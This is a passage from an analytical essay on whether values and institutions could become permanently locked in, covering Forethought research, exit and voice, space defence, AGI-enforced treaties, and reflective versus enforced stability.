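Physical obstacles are the strongest, because neither agreement nor effort can remove them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within travellers' reach. Civilisations in separate clusters of galaxies could then never unite under one government, even if they all wanted to.

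A technical obstacle exists when people lack the tools or knowledge to make a change. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of filter lists, which volunteers maintain to block ads and other unwanted content on web pages. When Google redesigned how Chrome extensions work, the lists survived, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. Google could restore full support, but the volunteers couldn't. Technical obstacles tend to weaken as people learn more, unless a government stops them from learning.

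Political obstacles are other people who would have to agree or be defeated. Silva thinks persuasion and bargaining could overcome opposition to health care reform in the United States. These methods depend on having something to offer or withhold, so they would work less well for people whose labour and taxes nobody needed.

Motivational obstacles are the hardest to classify. Australia almost certainly won't invade Tuvalu, but Southwood points out that it easily could. He and Geoffrey Brennan once proposed that something is feasible for a person if she would be reasonably likely to succeed if she tried. He now discusses a case in which the champion swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and can't bring himself to save a drowning man. The case is a problem for the proposal because Phelps would succeed if he tried, but he is unable to try.

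A dictator with an ordinary human mind is like Australia. His rule is soft lock-in because he could give up power, however unlikely that is. A government of AI systems that can never want to amend the constitution is more like Phelps. If nobody else can amend it either, it seems reasonable to call this hard lock-in.

Silva counts other people's motivation as a soft constraint, but not one's own. On that view, the dictator's stubbornness is an obstacle for his subjects but not for him. It is normally a weaker obstacle than a law of nature, because people change their minds. But if designers could keep what powerful actors want from changing, it might become nearly as hard to overcome.

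### When the alternative disappears

Even hard lock-in need not be permanent, because an outsider or an accident might end it. An arrangement is permanent in principle if no route to change remains, and permanent in practice if routes remain but none is likely to succeed within the period considered.

A physical model illustrates the difference. Abbas (2026), in *Energy-fed commitment*, describes a structure that can settle into either of two states, like a ball that can rest in either of two valleys. The ball enters one valley at random. It is then knocked at intervals, and its valley gets steeper each time it rolls back. After enough knocks, the other valley disappears. Random jostling from heat can still carry the ball past a fixed threshold, and Abbas counts this as a reversal because the structure would then reorganise permanently.

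In the main simulation, each knock reversed about 29 per cent of the surviving structures if their valleys didn't get steeper. If the valleys did steepen, the share fell from 28 per cent at the first knock to about 1 in 8,000 at the ninth. A structure has a chance of lasting forever under repeated knocks only if the steepening never stops, and no real material can stiffen without limit. Structures lasted about 27 further knocks on average when the steepening levelled off before the other valley had disappeared, and about 350 when it levelled off somewhat later, after the other valley had gone.

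In the model, reversal cost is also separate from duration. The height of the slope the ball must climb is a kind of reversal cost, but whether the ball gets over it also depends on the jostling. With the same steepening rule and knocks of the same size, 49 per cent of structures survived ten knocks at a low temperature and only 33 per cent at a higher one.

The model is only an analogy for societies. Abbas writes about physical structures, such as elastic networks and crumpled sheets, and does not estimate how fast any real one would stiffen. The random kicks from heat in the model have no maximum size, so a large enough one always comes eventually. Shocks to a society may have an upper limit, and a regime that can withstand the worst of them might never fall by chance. People, unlike the ball in the model, can also plan a way out. Still, the model shows that removing the alternative state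 is not enough to make a choice permanent.

### The outer limits

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask in their Forethought paper what could end an institution that dominated the world and had loyal AI systems doing its work. They are not very worried about natural disasters. Ord estimated the risk that such disasters will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years.

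An AI civilisation should be much better at surviving natural disasters. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. In one to two billion years, the changing sun will make Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals, and it will probably swallow the planet several billion years later. By then the institution would have had plenty of time to spread to other solar systems.

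Other threats would be harder to avoid. The institution might meet a more powerful alien civilisation, although Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite models in which humans are unlikely to see one for billions of years. Usable energy will eventually run out under the second law of thermodynamics. There may also be unexpected physical events, such as a "Big Rip" in which the expansion of space tears everything apart. Finnveden and his colleagues know of no such event that standard cosmology predicts, but people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred of its 13 billion years.

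They are especially confident that a civilisation with AGI could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology to stay stable. They are less sure about trillions of years but, leaving aliens aside, their best guess is that stability for that long is more likely than not to be possible. They think their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent, though they cannot rule out every way in which the values of AI systems might drift. These estimates are about whether somebody could build such a society, not whether anybody will.

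No system of values, institutions or power is strictly permanent in principle, because keeping it going takes energy, and the energy will run out. Even if "permanent" only means lasting until the civilisation ends, nobody can rule out disruption by aliens, unforeseen physical events or gradual drift before then. A single institution that ruled an isolated cluster of galaxies would come closest, because no outsider could ever reach it, but it could still change from within.

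Losses can meet the standard, because nothing has to maintain them. If the only copy of a poem burns and nobody remembers it, the poem is gone. If the current picture of cosmic expansion is right, a galaxy that has moved out of reach is gone too. Human extinction would also be permanent, even if another species or aliens later took our place, as MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay.

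## Local and global lock-in: exit and outside competition

A lock-in is local if it covers only one society among others, and global if it covers every powerful actor in the civilisation. Japan's Tokugawa order was at most a local lock-in. For two centuries nobody inside the country managed to reopen the ports, but in 1853 an American naval officer with four ships forced the government to reconsider.

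Lock-in can be global without covering every person or place, as long as it covers every powerful actor. The Sentinelese have long driven visitors away from their island in the Bay of Bengal. If they kept living by their own rules under a locked-in world government, the lock-in would still be global, because nothing they do affects what happens elsewhere.

Reach, meaning how much of the world a lock-in covers, is also different from uniformity, meaning whether the result is the same everywhere.

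| | Same everywhere | Different from place to place |
|---|---|---|
| One society | A party that imposes identical laws on every province | Tokugawa Japan, where each domain had its own laws |
| Every powerful actor | A world government with one constitution | A thousand groups that each keep their own star systems and customs forever |

Uniformity alone is weak evidence of lock-in. In 1750 monarchs ruled most of the world's people, but each monarchy could fall separately, and most have since fallen.

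### How outsiders disturb a local lock-in

Conquest is the most obvious way for outsiders to end a local lock-in. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before Spanish soldiers and their Indigenous allies invaded it.

The threat of conquest can be enough. Japan's government began rearming before anyone had attacked. The claim that it had almost completely suppressed guns until then is probably too strong, since the historian David Howell has shown that Japanese farmers owned many matchlocks, which they used against boar and deer. But for two centuries, until the fleet arrived, nobody had needed better guns.

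From 1859, treaties opened several Japanese ports to foreign merchants, and the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains hostile to the shogun, bought modern rifles and steamships. Their armies helped bring down the shogunate in 1868. The case shows that outsiders can end a regime without meaning to, since the Americans had wanted ports and coal, not a new government.

Outsiders can also disturb a regime just by living better than the people under it. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier, as Finnveden et al. recount. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, toured France and Italy as a party official in the 1970s and later wrote that he came home wondering why Soviet people lived worse.

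Caplan (2005) called the underlying problem the totalitarian dilemma. A totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. To keep up with rival countries, it has to let its future leaders learn how those countries do things, and what they learn may demoralise them. If it keeps them ignorant, it may fall dangerously far behind.

Caplan has also suggested a way out of the dilemma. In a 2009 Econlib post, he argued that strict internal security and nuclear weapons could have kept Soviet communism going forever. A regime that nobody dares to invade can survive even if it is poor. Caplan (2010) therefore blamed the Soviet collapse on half-hearted leaders, and thought that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

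North Korea fits this argument so far. One family has ruled it since 1948, through two successions, next door to a far richer South Korea. It is much harder to argue that the regime will last forever, because each succession could produce a half-hearted leader. If each new ruler had a 10 per cent chance of being one, the regime would have about a 12 per cent chance of getting through twenty successions without one, which might take five hundred years.

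### Exit, voice and loyalty

People can also leave a firm, a school or a state that starts to serve them badly. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and staying to complain "voice". Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more reason to speak up.

In Nigeria, Hirschman saw customers' exit help the state railway stay inefficient, although exit is supposed to make badly run organisations improve. Lorries competed with the railway for long-distance freight, and the customers who cared most about good service switched to them. Those customers would also have complained loudest if they had stayed, and the railway could survive without them because the government covered its losses.

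The same thing can happen to a country. Suppose 10,000 people live in a city, 1,000 of them would join a protest, and the police can break up a crowd of no more than 800. If 300 of the 1,000 emigrate, the city loses only 3 per cent of its people, but the police can now break up a protest by the remaining 700. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and that neighbouring states helped by granting asylum freely.

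Exit still hurts the regime, because workers leave too. About one in six East Germans left between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled, until the government built the Berlin Wall. After that, it let out a few people it chose. From the 1960s it removed critics by releasing about 33,000 political prisoners to West Germany in return for money and goods.

In 1989, by contrast, tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary's newly opened border with Austria, and the protests at home grew. Hirschman concluded in a 1993 essay that exit and voice had reinforced each other. When people leave one at a time, those who stay may hardly notice, but a mass departure on television showed even loyal citizens that something was badly wrong. Some of the Leipzig demonstrators chanted that they were staying. Whether open borders weaken or protect a regime depends on who leaves, how visibly,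 and how much the regime needs them.

Exiles may also come back. Lenin spent most of the years from 1900 to 1917 abroad before returning to Russia, and the tsar's police could watch him there but could not easily arrest him. Under a global lock-in, he would have had no country to go to outside the regime's reach.

### What removing the outsiders is worth

Suppose a regime has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling to an internal cause, such as a coup, and a 0.4 per cent chance of falling to an external one.

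| What can still end the regime | Hazard per year | Average life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal and external causes | 0.5% | 200 years | 0.7% |
| External causes only | 0.4% | 250 years | 2% |
| Internal causes only | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |

If this regime took over the world, its average life would rise to 1,000 years. That would be a disaster for its subjects if it were cruel, but the regime would still be far from permanent, with only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

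The calculation treats the two hazards as separate, but they may not be. If half of the internal hazard came from officials who had seen how foreigners live, removing foreign countries would cut it to 0.05 per cent a year, and the regime would last 2,000 years on average. But a foreign enemy can also hold a regime together, as the emperor's threat did in Genoa. A reader of Caplan's 2005 post similarly objected that a would-be world dictator would have no foreign enemy to justify his extraordinary powers. If losing its enemies doubled the regime's internal hazard to 0.2 per cent, it would last only 500 years on average.

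Caplan concluded that the great political danger is movement towards world government. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that a unified world would remove the outside causes of instability. They add that we can infer little from the absence of a world government so far, because one has been technically feasible for only a short time.

### Defence-dominance

A singleton, Bostrom's single highest decision-maker, could keep outsiders from interfering, but so could defence-dominance. MacAskill discusses this in his Forethought essay as a situation in which holding territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it. Even a weak state could then keep its territory. If every state were this safe, the world's borders might stop moving even though nobody ruled the world.

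Past periods of defence-dominance have ended. Castles favoured defenders until gunpowder artillery improved, and trenches did until armies learned to combine tanks, aircraft and infantry. MacAskill accepts this, but thinks defenders could keep their advantage for good if they still had it once there was nothing important left to invent. Whether they would still have it is very uncertain, since nobody today knows what the last weapons will be.

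He thinks indefinite defence-dominance is most plausible in space, and the question might come up early. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) has tried to work out who would win a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each home to a civilisation that uses all its stars' energy. The attackers could fire lasers from millions of stars at once, powerful enough to destroy a planet in a fraction of a second and impossible to see coming, but they would have trouble aiming. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so attackers there would see our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit after five million years, but anything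 with an engine could have moved out of the way.

Projectiles that steer themselves would solve the aiming problem but arrive more slowly than light. One travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would give the defenders more than 250,000 years of warning if they saw the launch. A slight push would be enough to send it past its target into empty space, and would take far less energy than the launch. An invasion fleet would be even easier to spot, because it would have to brake for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that a prepared galaxy could hold out almost indefinitely. Rob Wiblin, who presented the analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2026, expects a stable patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it.

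MacAskill's argument, however, is about star systems, and Millidge concedes that attackers and defenders are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a space habitat can change its speed by one kilometre per second without the attackers knowing. By the time a beam arrives from Andromeda, the habitat could be up to 17 light years from where they expected it. The nearest star is only 4.2 light years away, so light from the habitat and the beam sent back would take about eight and a half years in total, and the habitat would be within twice the Earth–Sun distance of its expected position. Millidge still gives defenders a small advantage at this range, but that may not deter an attacker with ten times the resources.

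Millidge's defence would also require settlers to break up their stars for fuel and live in scattered, moving habitats, which wastes energy and slows communication. Settlers who built around their stars, as most would presumably prefer, would be easy targets. A group's claim would therefore be secure only once it had built its defences, which could be long after it arrived. Millidge expects short wars early on where rival settlers reach the same galaxy at the same time.

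In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about space warfare, arguing that attackers could strike without warning from many directions, for example by steering asteroids, and that their victims might never learn whom to retaliate against. He and Millidge disagree partly because they have different defenders in mind, and Millidge agrees that a civilisation living on planets is extremely vulnerable. They also disagree about how easily defenders could see an attack coming, and nobody has any experience that could settle that question.

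Even a perfect defence of a star system would prevent only conquest. Its settlers might still change their values after listening to their neighbours' broadcasts, sell the system, or quarrel among themselves.

### Treaties enforced by AGI

Rival countries might instead agree to lock in some of the rules between them. Two countries could each train AGI systems to enforce a treaty, as a single dominant power could with a constitution. MacAskill says they would also need a verifiable agreement that every military and police robot in both countries would obey the treaty, which would require reliable ways of reading an AI system's goals from its inner workings. Both sides might want this because war and economic conflict are expensive, though they might prefer a treaty that expires.

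Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that getting different actors to agree is a larger obstacle to stability than its cost. But they speculate that AI could make agreement easier. Two countries often fail to reach a deal that would benefit both because neither can trust the other to keep it. If they could jointly design an AI system whose goal was to uphold the compromise, and give it enough military power to enforce the deal, neither would have to trust the other.

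The hard part is checking for hidden robots and factories. Even an inspector who can read the goals of every robot she is shown can't check a factory she doesn't know about. Handing over power is also risky, because the first country to put its army under the treaty is vulnerable until the other follows. The countries could hand over their armies in small steps, but each would still need to know how large the other's army was.

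A treaty also doesn't bind countries that haven't signed it. If two countries froze their weapons at today's level and a third kept developing new ones, the third might eventually defeat both. To prevent this, the signatories would have to bring in every power that could become a threat, or stop new ones from arising. The treaty would then serve much the same role as a world government, at least in military matters.

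### Closing the exit

A world government could lose its monopoly if some of its subjects left Earth and built a rival power elsewhere. Finnveden and his colleagues therefore list settling uninhabited parts of space among the things a dominant institution would need to prevent. A country can stop its own citizens from leaving, as East Germany did by closing its border, and it might also stop its rivals from reaching space.

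In the 10 November 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" in this way. SpaceX could give the country around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its giant reusable rocket, Starship, is flying. The United States also plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its missile defence programme. An interceptor that can hit a climbing missile could probably also hit a rocket carrying satellites or settlers.

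The interceptors don't exist yet. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* describes the constellation as the most audacious part of Golden Dome. The idea dates from Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal from Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. According to FPRI (2026), the debates then were about how many satellites it would take and how to launch them. The number is large because satellites in low orbit keep moving. If only one in 200 were within range of a launch site at any moment, it would take about 200 to stop one rocket and 2,000 to stop ten that took off together. Cheap launches make such numbers more realistic.

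Parrack and Davidson discussed how rivals could fight back with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. The Space Review reports on leaked documents in which Russia and China are already planning weapons against Starlink, SpaceX's communications network. A Chinese presentation called the network a "space blockade" and proposed cheap weapons that could destroy satellites faster than SpaceX could replace them.

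It is also unclear how long the lead would last. Reusable boosters are a large part of why SpaceX's launches are cheap, and CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026) notes that China recovered its first orbital-class booster this summer and that LandSpace, a Chinese start-up, recovered one a few weeks later. The American government aims to make more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year possible by 2030.

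Parrack expects the United States to build the means to shut rivals out but choose not to use them. If he is right, the exit would stay open only as long as each new administration chose to keep it open. A rival that expected to be shut out might attack while it still could, so closing the exit could make war more likely before it brought any stability.

### When a local lock-in is enough

Most local lock-ins matter little to the rest of the world. If the American fleet had never come to Japan and the Tokugawa still ruled there, European history might have been much the same for a long time.

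According to MacAskill, one country's lock-in could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of global power or eventually came to dominate the world. If it dominated the world, its local lock-in would become global.

Fast economic growth might bring this about without a war. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an EA Forum post, summarises an argument that a country with more than half of the world's resources could increase its share just by refusing to trade. The argument depends on larger economies growing faster, for instance because they produce more new ideas. Suppose one country has an output of 60 and grows at 6 per cent a year, while everyone else together has 40 and grows at 4 per cent, and each growth rate keeps rising in proportion to output. The country's share would rise to 69 per cent after ten years and 86 per cent after fifteen. If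 both sides grew at the same rate, it would stay at 60 per cent. No economy could speed up like this for long, and the argument fails if the country needs foreign goods or ideas, or if others can copy its inventions.

A country with secure borders and only a tenth of the world's resources could still lock in how that tenth is used. This would rule out any outcome that has to hold everywhere, but not necessarily one that only has to hold in most places. If one permanent slave state survives among a thousand free ones, most people may be free, but a world without slavery is no longer possible.

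A society that gives up growth and new technology to stay stable will find it harder to keep its share. A world government with no rivals could do this safely. A single country would be as vulnerable as Japan was in 1853, when it faced American warships it could not match, unless defence was so strong that even the most advanced fleet could not threaten it.

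## Stability by reflection and stability by enforcement

A regime with no foreign rivals can still fall to its own people, unless they can't change it or don't want to. Suppose two societies have abolished private ownership of land. In the first, the police arrest anyone who argues for bringing it back. In the second, people have debated the law freely for centuries and looked hard for objections to it. They still prefer common ownership, though they would change the law if somebody gave them a good enough reason. A well-informed observer gives each society a 91 per cent chance of keeping its law for another century.

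An arrangement has enforced stability if it lasts because somebody blocks or punishes attempts to change it, whatever people think of it, as in the police state. It has reflective stability if it lasts because the people concerned would still endorse it after informed and free reflection, as in the thoughtful society.

There is a good case that both laws are locked in. In either society, anyone who hoped to buy a farm would probably never be able to. The working definition depends only on how likely a feature is to stay within a narrower range than was open before, so it treats the two laws alike.

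The case for counting only the police state as locked in is that the thoughtful society's law depends entirely on people's judgement, which responds to reasons. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will discover a serious flaw in common ownership this century. If somebody does, the thoughtful society will repeal its law nine times out of ten, and if nobody does, it will keep it. The overall chance of repeal is therefore 9 per cent. The police state has the same chance of losing its law in a revolt, but that chance doesn't depend on whether anybody finds a flaw.

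| | Chance of repeal overall | If a serious flaw comes to light | If none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police state | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Thoughtful society | 9% | 90% | 0% |

The two laws are equally durable, but how long the law lasts depends on its quality only in the thoughtful society. If the observer decided that both laws probably had a serious flaw that people would discover, she would stop calling the thoughtful society's law locked in, but her forecast for the police state would not change. Calling a reflective society locked in therefore involves guessing about arguments nobody has thought of yet.

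An arrangement can also have both kinds of stability. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with somebody he has long wanted to see, and stays willingly. The law against murder is similar, because the police enforce it and nearly everyone would vote to keep it.

### Belief by authority and by inquiry

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), compared several ways of settling opinion. One is to cling to what one already believes. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce thought this method rarely works for long, because people keep meeting others who disagree and begin to suspect that they may be right.

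A state can make beliefs more stable by teaching one doctrine to the young, hiding the alternatives and frightening dissenters into silence. Peirce called this the method of authority, and he thought it had kept some religions going for very long periods, although none of their creeds had stayed exactly the same. Its weakness is that no institution can control opinion on every subject. Some people will begin to doubt when they notice that people in other countries and ages believed different things, and that they hold their own beliefs only because of how they grew up.

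Caplan's Soviet officials, who lost faith after seeing how foreigners lived, fit this account well. A world government would have no foreign countries to worry about, but it would still have to hide or rewrite history. Peirce also assumed that censors can't attend to everything, which might no longer be true if a government could assign an AI system to watch each person.

Peirce didn't think free discussion was enough either. If people just follow what seems reasonable to them, their opinions develop like taste, a process that removes the effects of some accidents and "only magnifies that of others". A man who consults only his conscience may conclude that polygamy is immoral, then learn that many Hindus, whom Peirce considered equally cultured, think the Christian way of treating women is immoral. Accidents of history shaped both opinions, even though no government told either side what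 to think.

Peirce thought science avoids this problem because its answers depend on something outside human minds, so anyone who investigates for long enough will reach the same conclusion. It is much less clear that moral questions have answers of this kind.

### Truces and shared principles

*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), by the political philosopher John Rawls, is about institutions rather than beliefs. Groups that disagree deeply may keep the peace only because none expects to win a fight. Rawls called this a modus vivendi, or truce, "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". His example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when both sides believed that rulers should suppress heresy. In France, Henry IV granted toleration to the Protestants in 1598, when they had soldiers and fortified towns. The crown took their fortresses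 in the 1620s, and Louis XIV ended toleration in 1685.

In an overlapping consensus, people of different faiths support the same political principles, each for reasons found in their own faith. They would keep supporting those principles even if their own side became strong enough to impose its will. Rawls later called this "stability for the right reasons", and *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* discusses the phrase.

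Rawls thought that an arrangement based on self-interest alone could not be stable. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, challenges the underlying assumption that self-interested people are incapable of restraint and cooperation. AGI could also weaken Rawls's argument, because an AGI-enforced treaty could preserve a truce long after one side had become much stronger. A truce might then last as long as a consensus. Protestants might still care whether they were safe because their neighbours accepted them or because robots held their neighbours back.

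### Ord's three dystopias

Ord uses "unrecoverable dystopia" to mean a civilisation that survives but is stuck in a terrible form. He divides these dystopias into three kinds, according to how many of their inhabitants want them.

In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the world as it is and imposes it on everyone else. The EA Forum topic page on dystopias gives George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the best-known fictional example and North Korea as a possible local one, and the stability of both would be enforced.

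An undesired dystopia is a society that nobody wants but that people cannot coordinate to change. In a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander, a society has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help to kill anyone who breaks either rule. They all hate the system but obey because they expect the others to. This is stability by enforcement, although the society has no ruler and the victims enforce the rules themselves.

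Other undesired dystopias persist without punishment. If each person gains by taking more of a shared resource, whatever the others do, together they may use it up, even though they would all prefer that everyone took less. This outcome lasts because nobody can improve it by acting alone, which is neither reflective nor enforced stability.

In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have, but they are misguided, and that world "falls far short of what they could have achieved" (Ord, quoted by Formation Research). Bostrom imagines a society that hands over all its activities to AI systems or digital copies of people that turn out not to be conscious. These systems and copies might insist that their lives were going well, but none of them could enjoy those lives.

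A desired dystopia, a bad world that its inhabitants endorse, is reflectively stable if no amount of reflection would reveal their mistake. Reflective stability therefore can't guarantee a good outcome. The dystopia isn't reflectively stable if people endorse it only because they lack information that would reveal the mistake. People may also disagree about whether there is a mistake at all. A classical utilitarian might call a world a dystopia even if everyone in it permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in rich countries do now, because a world designed for happiness could contain far more of it.

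### Three tests

One way to tell the two kinds of stability apart is to ask what would happen if nobody were punished for criticising an arrangement, organising against it or leaving. The test should leave other punishments, such as those for theft, in place. When Montreal's police went on strike for a day in October 1969, looters emptied shops and robbers held up several banks, but this hardly shows that the people of Montreal rejected the law against theft. The test should also remove punishments by people other than the police, since Alexander's society needs no police. Peirce pointed out that even where speech is legally free, respectable people can make life miserable for someone with a forbidden opinion.

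Another test is whether a system survives free debate. East Germany's failed within months. People began to argue openly in the autumn of 1989, and the following March most voters chose parties that wanted to unite with West Germany. Surviving a short debate is weaker evidence than failing one, because some arguments take a long time to understand. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the example of trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

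A third test is new evidence that people would themselves consider relevant. Someone who thinks torture is always wrong needn't change her mind on learning that it sometimes works. But if people support a caste system because they believe some families are born more intelligent, their support should weaken when they learn that this is false.

| | If nobody punished dissent | After long, free debate | If people saw evidence of a serious flaw |
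|---|---|---|---|
| Police state's land law | Probably ends | Probably ends | Lasts as long as the police enforce it |
| Thoughtful society's land law | Lasts | Lasts | Probably ends |
| Alexander's electric shocks | Ends | Ends, if people can agree to stop together | Lasts, because everyone already knows it is bad |
| A ruler whose citizens are designed to endorse him | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts |

### Citizens made to agree

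The subjects of the dictator in MacAskill's Forethought essay sincerely support him because he designed them to, whereas many people in *The Handmaid's Tale* secretly dislike their regime.

If people's endorsement of an arrangement were the only test, this regime would count as reflectively stable. We could exclude it by requiring that nobody deliberately gave people the values that lead them to endorse an arrangement. But parents deliberately teach their children to be honest, so this requirement would also exclude most ordinary upbringing.

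The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested a narrower condition, that people's acceptance of a coercive power doesn't help to justify it if that power produced the acceptance. Parents who teach honesty would meet this condition, but a democracy that teaches children the value of democracy in state schools might not.

Following Peirce's argument, we could instead ask whether people would keep their view after learning where it came from. A modern democrat can accept that she would probably have been a monarchist in 1700 and still have good reasons for preferring democracy. But a competent designer could make citizens who would also pass this test, because they would know exactly why they love their ruler and be grateful to him for it.

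A more promising condition is that people's support must depend on what the ruler does. If he began starving a province for his own amusement, citizens designed to love him unconditionally would still love him, so their support doesn't meet the condition. Most people who grow up respecting their government would eventually turn against one that did this, so their support does. The condition would also exclude the harshest kinds of indoctrination, which seems right.

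A subtler designer could get around even this by behaving fairly well, leaving his citizens open to argument and choosing their initial intuitions so that honest reflection usually led them back to supporting him. Parents also influence their children's starting points, but clumsily, and millions of parents do so in different directions.

MacAskill worries that a society could lose this variety even without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designs its successors could end it by putting "too heavy a thumb on the scales". Even if each designed person reasoned as freely as anyone alive today, the society would still lack people whose starting points nobody in power had chosen.

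Designing people would also make their contentment weaker evidence that nothing is wrong with their situation. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't organise in this way, and people kill some 200 million of them a day. Digital workers designed to enjoy serving others would be able to speak up but never would, even if something were wrong with their situation.

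### Would everyone reach the same values?

We could ask what people would endorse after ideal reflection, rather than what they endorse now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI aim for what people would choose if they understood more, thought faster and were closer to the people they hope to be. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, the AI would predict these improved wishes and identify the ones that converge.

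People alive today might reject what their improved selves would choose. If the AI imposed that choice anyway, the result would in practice be stable through enforcement, even though people would have endorsed it after enough thought. Under the proposal, the AI would also have little to act on if people's wishes don't converge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would converge enough to produce a nearly ideal future. A surprising number of readers of their drafts disagreed, and thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it.

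People already agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly. Someone who cares only about pleasure might want to live in unbroken, uniform bliss, while someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's preferences might pity a person who had hardly any preferences. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation.

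Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start together are bound to be close after 10 metres but could be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by five degrees, the gap is less than a metre after 10 metres and nearly nine miles after 100 miles.

They also describe reflection as a partly random walk. If each step is one metre in a random direction, a walker will typically be 10 metres from the start after 100 steps and 100 metres away after 10,000. Two such walkers will typically be about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the start.

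This assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place. If each walker instead goes a tenth of the way back towards the same tree before every step, they will typically be about 2.3 metres from the tree and 3.2 metres from each other, however long they walk. Even a fairly weak pull keeps them together, so the disagreement is about whether moral reflection has such a pull.

A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), suggested that although most people aren't trying to discover moral truths, the few who are could slowly move everyone else towards them through slight but steady influence. Moorhouse replied that bad ideas might spread more easily than good ones. The reader thought the truth-seekers would still have some effect unless false views systematically spread more easily than true ones. He accepted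 that his argument also requires some people to be able to find the moral truth.

Past moral progress might be evidence of a pull. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, and that this is evidence for objective moral facts. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that the agreement could have other causes. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several, including that liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies. If so, the trend might not continue once human labour has no economic value.

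Their main argument against convergence, which doesn't depend on history, starts from the idea that any objective moral truths will probably strike most people as strange. If believing a moral claim always brings some motivation to act on it, people who like their lives may avoid learning the truth. If it doesn't, people may learn the truth and ignore it.

If there are no objective moral truths, people will start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways, so there is little reason to expect them to reach the same values. Even two people who think that only pleasure matters would still have to agree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have them. If there are ten such questions and they have an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they have only an 11 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten.

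This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to agree on the best possible future, but reflective stability requires much less agreement than that. Rawls assumed that free people would always disagree about religion and the good life, but thought they could still support the same political principles. A hedonist and a Catholic with very different ideas of the best future can both have good reasons to keep elections and free speech.

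A reader in the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread* made a similar objection to Moorhouse and MacAskill's picture of the future as a voyage to one small island. He preferred to think of society as the ship, which people can improve without agreeing on a destination. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise than in convergence. For example, one group might build the society it wants across the Milky Way while another settles more distant galaxies.

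### If every starting point led to the same place

If free reflection made all ideologies converge completely, there would be less for anyone to lock in. Suppose any of four ideologies might dominate the world next century, but such reflection would eventually turn all of them into the same fifth one. Knowing which of the four dominated first wouldn't help anyone predict the final result, so the fifth ideology's success wouldn't be path-dependent, however long it lasted.

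In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that people could stabilise many different values, but they accept that this claim would be more limited if all institutions that took philosophy far enough ended up behaving alike. Only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could then keep distinctive values, and path-dependence would come from whether a society reflects. For example, if a dictator had an even chance of banning philosophy forever, his success or failure would greatly affect which values lasted.

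Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the possibility that reflection would lead humans to agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. In that case, it would make little difference in the long run which humans were in charge, as long as they reflected and acted on their conclusions, but it could matter enormously whether humans or AI systems were in charge.

### Stable except for approved changes

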